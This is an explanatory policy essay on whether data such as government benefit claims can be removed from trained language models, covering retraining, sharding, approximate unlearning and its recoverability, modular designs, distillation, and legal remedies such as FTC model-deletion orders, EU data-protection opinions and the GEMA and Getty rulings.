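Retraining protects people fully only if nobody keeps the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a set of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of them. The differences between the old and new versions helped reveal the removed texts. Given the first half of each removed text, one small retrained model completed only 0.4% exactly. The old model completed 10.1%, and the researchers recovered 22.4% by using both. On a larger model the gain was smaller, from 38.4% to 43.8%. The method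 also worked on simulated medical records. If the developer had published the old weights, or a customer had saved a copy, releasing a retrained model could make it easier to find out what the claims file contained.

### Splitting the training data into shards

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, a way to retrain only part of a system. The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. Because the models never exchange what they have learned, the developer can remove a record by retraining only the model whose shard contained it. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves the weights before each new slice, so retraining can start from the copy saved just before the record was added.

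Let C be the cost of a full run, S the number of shards and n the number of shards that contain any of the unwanted records. Leaving the slices aside, retraining costs about

C × n / S

With 20 shards and a full run at $500 million, removing data that sits in one shard costs $25 million. The saving shrinks quickly if the records are scattered. When k records fall into the shards at random, the expected number of shards holding at least one of them is

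S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

The claimant with 48 monthly payment rows would by this formula have rows in about 18 of the 20 shards.

| Records to remove | Shards to retrain | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 million claims, kept together in one shard | 1 of 20 | $25 million |
| One claimant's 48 payment rows, scattered at random | 18 of 20 | $460 million |
| All 50 million claims, scattered at random | 20 of 20 | $500 million |

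Removing one person can therefore take almost 20 times as much computation as removing the whole database. A developer could avoid this by putting each source in its own shard, but it would have to record the sources, which a developer hiding the claims would not do.

SISA also has drawbacks in use, because each of the 20 models has learned from only a twentieth of the data and all of them have to process every question. *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning methods, finds that using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but leaves the developer with more models to train and maintain. Later versions split the data more cleverly or retrain only small adapters, but the review concludes that the basic problem remains. No frontier developer has said that it trains its main models this way.

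### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a new training run. The simplest methods reverse the training step, moving each weight in the direction that makes a claimant's real digits less likely, usually while continuing ordinary training on other data to keep the model useful. Other methods scramble the model's internal signals when a text concerns the unwanted subject, or train the model to answer "I don't know".

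In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They applied three unlearning methods to a model with 8 billion parameters, using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the model on some of the "forgotten" facts and asked it about the others. Retraining would not have restored the others if they had been removed, but the model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy on those it had learned in its main training.

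Deeb and Roger's results were more encouraging for facts they had added by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods kept recovery of invented people's birth years below 35%. They suspected that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse, but they had tested only one such dataset. If they were right, approximate unlearning might work for data added by fine-tuning, which is where claimants need it most.

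A test on invented personal records has since weakened that hope. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) made up 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models until both reproduced every answer exactly, then used five methods to remove some of the records. Several methods seemed to work well, and after one the model answered postcode questions with nonsense. But the unlearning had left a pattern in the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, and the researchers used it to recover up to 97% of the postcodes, scored character by character.

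The five methods included gradient difference, one of the two that had performed well on Deeb and Roger's birth years. The earlier test may have missed information that remained. Training the model to say "I don't know" mostly hid the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no errors, the model's error on birth years was 0.82 when the researchers asked normally and 0.03 when they looked past that reply. Even the most resistant method left enough information for a search of likely postcodes to beat random guessing. A model fine-tuned without the records showed no such trace.

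The postcode test covered only five people, so the 97% is a rough figure. The researchers also had access to the weights, which chatbot users do not. Approximate unlearning may therefore be a reasonable way to stop a public product from revealing a claimant's number. It is a poor remedy for a conflict of interest, because the developer has the weights and is the party the agency has reason to distrust. Testing for canary records through the chatbot would not prove that the data is gone, since the unlearning could have hidden those records too.

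Developers can also restore removed text by accident. They often store a model's weights with fewer digits of precision to make it cheaper to run. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) reports that this compression restored removed content in models that had passed tests at higher precision. None of the seven methods it examined combined thorough removal, a useful model and resistance to compression. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone revealed little of the personal records they tested, so the danger may depend on the kind of data. Newer methods do better, though not on all text. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a measure of word-for-word recall stayed below 1 on books after compression but rose from about 1 to 6 on news articles.

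Ordinary further training can also undo unlearning. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested models with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. The original model scored 83.2%, and the strongest of nine unlearning methods cut this to 44.1%. After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, the score rose to 78.3%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes such reversals to unlearning that changes the dominant patterns in a model's internal signals, because later training easily undoes those changes. The paper's alternative method targets weaker patterns and resists recovery better, but it was tested on dangerous knowledge and historical dates rather than private records.

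The most robust method of removing data saves developers less money. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, suppressed its ability in Korean, and distilled it into a new model with random starting weights. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed teacher, and in some tests about as slowly as a model that had never been trained on Korean. Another version uses less computing by starting from a copy of the teacher partly scrambled with noise. At its strongest setting, it matched full retraining with 60–80% of the computing.

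At that rate, repairing a $500 million model would cost $300–400 million. The method has one advantage for a developer with poor records, because Lee and colleagues had to label only 0.01% of the training data. But they tested whether a skill came back, and a model that has lost its ability to use Korean can still retain some of the sentences it memorised.

### Keeping the records apart from the start

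Removal is much easier if the records never mix with the rest of the model. With retrieval, the records stay in an outside store, so deleting a file keeps it out of future answers, as long as the agency and its supplier also delete the logs, caches and search indexes. An adapter, a small add-on to a fixed model, is nearly as easy to remove. Deleting it leaves the main model exactly as it was, unless the developer has merged the adapter into the main model and kept no earlier copy.

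Both designs suit a product for one agency. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the main training of a model. It uses a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's sub-networks, called experts. The researchers first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on public text. Each owner of private data then freezes a copy of this model and trains one additional expert on its own computers. The owner hands over the expert's weights and keeps the data. Because no other part of the model trains on that data, deleting the expert removes the data's influence completely.

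The researchers used seven collections, including news, code and mathematics, to stand in for data held by private owners. Adding the seven experts raised the model's average score from 42.4 to 52.4, with the largest gains in mathematics and code. A smaller version with four collections averaged 47.8, compared with 51.5 for an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data at once, using twice as much computing. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

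At two bytes a token, the invented claims database would come to about 50 billion tokens, the amount each FlexOlmo expert was trained on. An agency could therefore train such an expert itself and withdraw it later, but the expert would still contain some of the records. FlexOlmo's researchers tried to extract 10,000 documents from a mathematics collection. They recovered 1.6% from a model trained on that collection, 0.7% from the combined model, and 0.1% from a public model that was not trained on it. They advise owners of private data to train their experts with differential privacy.

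Keeping the influence of each owner's data separate also gets harder after the main training. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that freezing the shared layers does not work for the later training that teaches a model skills such as using tools. Its method instead lets each expert's training change the shared layers and then averages the results. Some influence from each owner's data therefore stays in those layers after that owner's expert is removed.

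Other methods reserve part of an ordinary model for chosen data. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the approach, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues refined it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and let articles labelled as biology change only a small reserved part of each layer. After training, they set that part to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the level of a normal model, the same as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. A model treated with conventional unlearning needed 13 million. The reserved design made training about 5–6% less efficient.

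Reserving weights for the data to be removed also worked when some of that data had no label. In a test with English and Spanish stories, 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish taught the rest of the model only as much as 965,000 tokens would normally teach, or about 0.7%. The unlabelled text mostly changed the weights already reserved for Spanish. If a developer had reserved weights for benefit claims, a supposedly sanitised claim file included as ordinary text might also mostly change those weights. However, the test models were tiny by current standards, and the tests measured knowledge of a whole subject, whereas a 0.7% leak could include one person's complete record.

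Jin and colleagues showed that a developer can add such a compartment to a model that has already been trained. They added new experts to existing mixture-of-experts models, trained the models so that hazardous knowledge moved into the new experts, deleted those experts, and then used light unlearning to remove what remained. The same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning that undid the conventional method raised this model's biology score only from 32.4% to 42.8%. Deleting the experts changed this model's score on a test of general knowledge by less than three points.

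| Design | What the developer deletes | What may stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The stored file | Logs, caches and search indexes |
| Adapter | The adapter's weights | Any copy merged into the main model |
| FlexOlmo expert | The expert | Traces in shared layers, if later training changes them |
| Reserved weights | The reserved part of the model | A small leak into the other weights |

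All four designs require the developer to plan, before training, for possibly having to remove the data. A company with lawful access to an agency's records has good reason to do this, and the agency can require it in the contract, but a company that took the records secretly has no reason to label them.

### Distilled models and synthetic data

A developer can delete the claims and every model trained on them and still keep much of their value. Suppose it fine-tunes a model on the claims, uses that model to generate a million synthetic claims, and trains its next product on those. It then deletes the database and the fine-tuned model and truthfully certifies the deletion. Although the new product never processed the real claims, what it learned about claims comes from them.

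Distillation can pass on particular facts as well as general patterns. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teacher models on random data, which has no pattern to learn and can only be memorised. They then trained student models on the probabilities that a teacher assigned to some of the examples. The students also learned a good deal about the remaining examples, and in some cases learned all of them. A social security number is similar to random data because nothing else in the file predicts all of its digits. The result depends on access to the teacher's detailed probabilities, so it applies mainly to a developer distilling its own model.

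Filtering the teacher's output may not help. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats an experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues published in Nature in 2026, on how models transmit traits through hidden signals in data. In one version, the experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves owls and have it write lists of numbers. They discard any list that refers to owls and fine-tune a copy of the same original model on the rest. Cloud and colleagues found that students could still pick up the teacher's preference. A preference for owls is much simpler than a medical history, so this is only weak evidence that private records could pass to a student in the same way. It does show that a developer cannot prove a synthetic dataset harmless by searching it for names.

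These findings fit with those of Lee and colleagues, who suppressed the unwanted skill before distilling. A student model learns from whatever the teacher's outputs still reveal. If the developer distils first and removes data or a skill from the teacher afterwards, the student may retain it.

### Orders to delete models

US regulators have dealt with a version of this problem since 2019. That year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" it. In January 2021 the FTC reached a settlement that gave Everalbum, a photo storage company, 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" unlawfully collected user data (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech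 firms to kill their algorithms* explained the reasoning that an algorithm is a product of its data, so deleting only the data would leave the company with the benefit.

In March 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and destroy models built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC required similar deletions from Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition. None of these orders involved a large general-purpose model. Deleting a frontier model could cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars and disrupt every customer who relies on it, a much greater loss than a photo company faces when it deletes a face-recognition model.

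The FTC now seems less keen on the remedy. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained open. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, saw this as a possible change of course. The commission still orders companies to delete data itself. In June it ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach that exposed the data of more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

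### Do weights hold personal data?

European regulators can order a company to erase personal data it has processed unlawfully. Whether that power covers a model depends partly on whether its weights count as personal data, and regulators have disagreed about this.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. In its view, a model stores statistical relationships between fragments of text, and these fragments no longer refer to an identifiable person. The authority concluded that people could demand corrections to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself, and that unlawful training would not by itself make it unlawful to use the finished model.

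The European Data Protection Board took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant, whether by attacking the model directly or by asking it ordinary questions. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If the training was unlawful, regulators can impose fines, restrict the processing, or order the erasure of part of the dataset. If that is not enough, they can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model.

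The board's approach fits the experimental evidence better than Hamburg's. A large general model that processed each claim once might well pass the board's test, because researchers have recovered almost nothing that appeared only once in training data. A model fine-tuned on repeated payment rows would probably fail. A model that had gone through approximate unlearning would probably fail too, if the regulator examined the weights as Hu and colleagues did. Hamburg's argument is strongest for the general model, but Hamburg goes too far in applying it to every language model.

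### The Munich and London rulings

On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled on a related question about copyright. It rejected a claim by Getty Images that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. The judge found that the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of them, according to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

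A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. It found that song lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). Simple prompts could retrieve them. Germany's exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not storing lyrics in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

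The Munich and London rulings are both compatible with the view that a model contains a work if it has memorised it. The courts had different evidence in front of them. The Munich judges had lyrics that ChatGPT could recite, while the London judge found that no copies were in the weights. The Decoder, a German AI news site, was therefore a little too strong in calling the rulings a direct contradiction. The courts do differ in emphasis, since the Munich court considered it irrelevant how memorisation works in detail.

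Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Getty has permission to appeal on a point the London judge said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reported. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that even if Getty wins, the ruling might cover only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, because the weights behind the web version are stored on servers outside Britain.

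The Munich court also accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a model. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court still made them responsible for preventing further infringements, which in practice might mean output filters, licences, or retraining. A filter could stop a chatbot from repeating a claimant's diagnosis, but it wouldn't undo the training of an insurance product.

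These cases would help claimants only by analogy. Copyright does not protect bare facts such as a payment amount, and US federal agencies generally have no copyright in their own records. A lawyer could still cite the Munich reasoning to argue that a model contains a claimant's file if it reliably reproduces it.

### Could an order reach a model trained on state records?

No regulator or court has publicly ordered a developer to delete a model because it trained on state records. If the developer worked under a contract with a clause like GSA's, the agency could enforce the duty to delete fine-tuned weights. Deletion would be harder to compel if the developer received a copied database without a contract.

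Claimants cannot sue the company under the Privacy Act, and the destruction order that Judge Heytens suggested concerned DOGE members, whose agencies were already before the court.

The FTC can act against companies directly, but it has to show that their conduct was deceptive or unfair. If a developer had publicly promised not to train on government data, breaking the promise would be a fairly ordinary deception case. Without such a promise, the commission would have to show that the conduct caused substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid and that outweighed the benefits. Claimants could show that they had no reasonable way to avoid the harm more easily than app users could, since the law required them to hand over their details. Substantial harm would be harder to prove, because most claimants would never lose money or see their records appear anywhere.

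The commission would also have to be willing to bring the case. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, so an investigation of a company whose owner was close to the White House would depend on commissioners he had appointed or kept. Prosecutors might instead use the laws that let the government seize property derived from the theft of public records, arguing that a model trained on stolen claims is such property. That would be a new use of those laws, and the Justice Department also answers to the president.

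European claimants are in a stronger position. If the hypothetical agency were in the EU, a regulator independent of the government could order the developer to erase the data and, as a last resort, the model. The developer would also be responsible for its own use of the records, regardless of what the official who supplied them had done.

Any regulator or judge would have to consider whether the remedy was proportionate. The 50 billion tokens of claims would be about a third of one per cent of a 15-trillion-token training set. A judge would probably hesitate to destroy a $500 million model over such a small share, especially if tests showed that it had memorised almost nothing from them. An order against the product that benefited most, such as a fine-tuned model for pricing disability insurance, would be much easier to justify, because the developer could comply without retraining its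 main model and would lose the product that made taking the records worthwhile.

An order would need careful wording, because the phrase "in whole or in part" in the FTC's orders is broad enough to cover a model trained on synthetic claims. Read literally, it could also cover every later model that learned from that model's outputs, which after a few years might include most of what the company sells. A judge would have to limit the order's reach, and could do so sensibly only with provenance records showing which models supplied training data for which others.

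Delay in enforcement favours the developer. When the FTC issued its order against Cambridge Analytica in 2019, the company had been insolvent for more than a year. AI developers replace their leading models much faster than courts usually decide cases, so an order might arrive after the model had been retired and newer models had been trained on its outputs. Early in the case, a judge could forbid the developer to distil the suspect model or train on its outputs, which would be far less drastic than deleting the model. The judge should also require a sealed copy of the weights, because deleting the model immediately would destroy the best evidence of what it learned from the claims.
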